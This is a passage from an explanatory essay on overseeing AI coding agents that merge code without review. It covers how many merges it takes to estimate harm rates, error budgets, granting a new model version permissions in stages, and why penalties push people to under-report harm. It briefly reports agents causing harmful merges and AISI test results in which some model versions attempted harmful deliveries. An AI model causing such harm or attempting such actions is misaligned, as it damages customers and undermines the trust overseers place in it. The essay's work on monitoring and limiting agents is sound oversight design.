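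Serious harm is rarer, so comparing rates of it takes far more data. A team would need about 23,500 merges in each group to distinguish a rate of 2 harmful merges per 1,000 from a rate of 1 per 1,000. Few companies could collect that many on their own before replacing the agent.

#### Withdrawing a freedom takes less evidence

An agent can be shown to be unsafe in far fewer merges than the thousands it takes to show that it is safe enough. If an agent causes harm in one of every 1,000 merges on average, the chance of two or more harmful merges in its first 100 is about 0.5%. A team that sees two would be right to stop unreviewed merging at once, without waiting for 3,000 merges.

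This supports giving a new agent few permissions at first and extending them gradually. It also means a single harmful merge should usually prompt an investigation rather than a permanent ban, since even an agent that meets the criterion will eventually cause one.

### Error budgets

Engineers who run large online services can use an error budget, a practice Google popularised, to decide when to slow down releases. They choose a target, such as keeping the service available 99.9% of the time, and treat the remaining 0.1% as the budget, which allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. While some of the budget is left, the team can release new features quickly. When it runs out, the team releases only repairs until the service is reliable again.

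A software team could give its agent a similar budget for harmful merges. For example, if the agent makes 900 unreviewed merges a quarter, the team might tolerate two that cause harm. After a third harmful merge, a person would have to approve every agent merge for the rest of the quarter.

An agent that causes harm once in 1,000 merges would exceed this budget in about 6% of quarters, or once every four years on average. One that causes harm three times as often would exceed it in about 51% of quarters. The budget would flag the worse agent within a few months and rarely flag the better one by chance. It would be much less useful for distinguishing two agents whose rates differed by a fifth.

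If every harm counts equally, a misprinted receipt uses up as much of the budget as a failed checkout. Setting the budget in dollars avoids this. With a budget of $6,000 a quarter, the shop could absorb a tax error that cost $900 in refunds, but the $50,000 checkout failure would use up more than eight quarters' budget.

Money is a poor measure of some harms, though. A budget sets how much failure the company will tolerate, but its customers haven't agreed to any. It would be wrong to accept one leak of home addresses a year because the company could afford the expected fines. For changes that could cause leaks, physical danger or permanent data loss, the shop should set no budget and require a person's approval from the start.

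An agreed budget also avoids some of the arguments that follow an accident, because the manager who wants to ban the agent and the programmer who wants to keep it have both accepted the limit in advance. Amazon set its reset to last 90 days. With a budget, the end of the reset would depend on results instead. For instance, the second review could be lifted on each system once it had gone a certain number of releases without a serious failure.

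### When a new version makes the count out of date

Vendors replace models faster than most teams can collect evidence about them. A team that merges 300 agent changes a month and gets a new model every two months will see only 600 merges from each version. Even if none of them causes harm, the team can conclude only that the rate of harmful changes is probably below 1 in 200.

If the team adds up the merges from successive versions, it assumes that those versions behave alike. In AISI's simulated challenges, attempted deliveries rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra, but fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. An old record could therefore make a new version look much safer or much more dangerous than it is. New standing instructions or tools can also change an agent's behaviour, even if the model stays the same.

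Pooling the data would help. If 50 companies each merged 300 changes a month from the same version, together they would reach 3,000 in six days. The vendor could organise this, but would still need the companies to report harm and would have to wait for faults that are slow to appear. Pooling also hides differences between companies, since an agent might be reliable on websites and unreliable on accounting software.

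A practical compromise is to give a new version of an agent the old version's permissions in stages. The new version first has to pass replays of the team's past incidents. It can then merge low-risk changes without review while people approve the rest, and it gets the remaining permissions as it builds a good record of its own. In the meantime, the team can keep using the old version for payment code if the vendor still offers it. This slows the adoption of better models, which is a real drawback when the new version makes fewer mistakes.

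### Penalties and honest counts

Every criterion based on past harm gives people a reason to report less of it. A programmer who depends on the agent may describe a harmful merge as routine maintenance if an honest report would bring back compulsory review. Suppose a team used to report 80% of its harmful merges, and introducing this penalty reduces that to 40%. The recorded rate halves even though the agent has not improved. The team also needs 7,500 merges with no reported harm, instead of 3,750, to show that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000.

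Vendors have a similar incentive to dispute their agents' part in an accident, particularly if customers might respond by restricting the product. Their explanations can still be true, and Amazon's account of the outdated wiki is plausible and specific. But it is safer to base a criterion on what happened to customers than on whether AI caused the failure, because someone will usually gain from a particular answer about the cause.

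Penalizing concealed harms more heavily than reported ones encourages reporting only if the penalty is large enough to offset the low chance of discovery. Suppose an organization deducts one point from an agent's budget for a harm the team reports itself and two for a harm that someone else discovers. If hidden harms have only a 20% chance of coming to light, hiding one loses an average of 0.4 points, compared with one point for reporting it. The deduction for a hidden harm would have to exceed five points before reporting lost fewer points on average. With deductions that large, one overlooked fault could exhaust the budget, even if nobody had meant to hide it.

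The shop would do better to rely less on voluntary reports. Refunds, rolled-back releases and customer complaints leave records whether or not anyone files a report, and a colleague outside the team can check a sample of them against the team's list of harmful merges. The shop can also keep the agent's budget separate from people's pay and appraisals, so that a programmer who reports a fault loses some convenience but not a bonus. A team that values its agent highly may still under-report to keep that convenience. For the most serious harms, the shop can remove that temptation by requiring a person's approval regardless of how many harmful merges have been counted.
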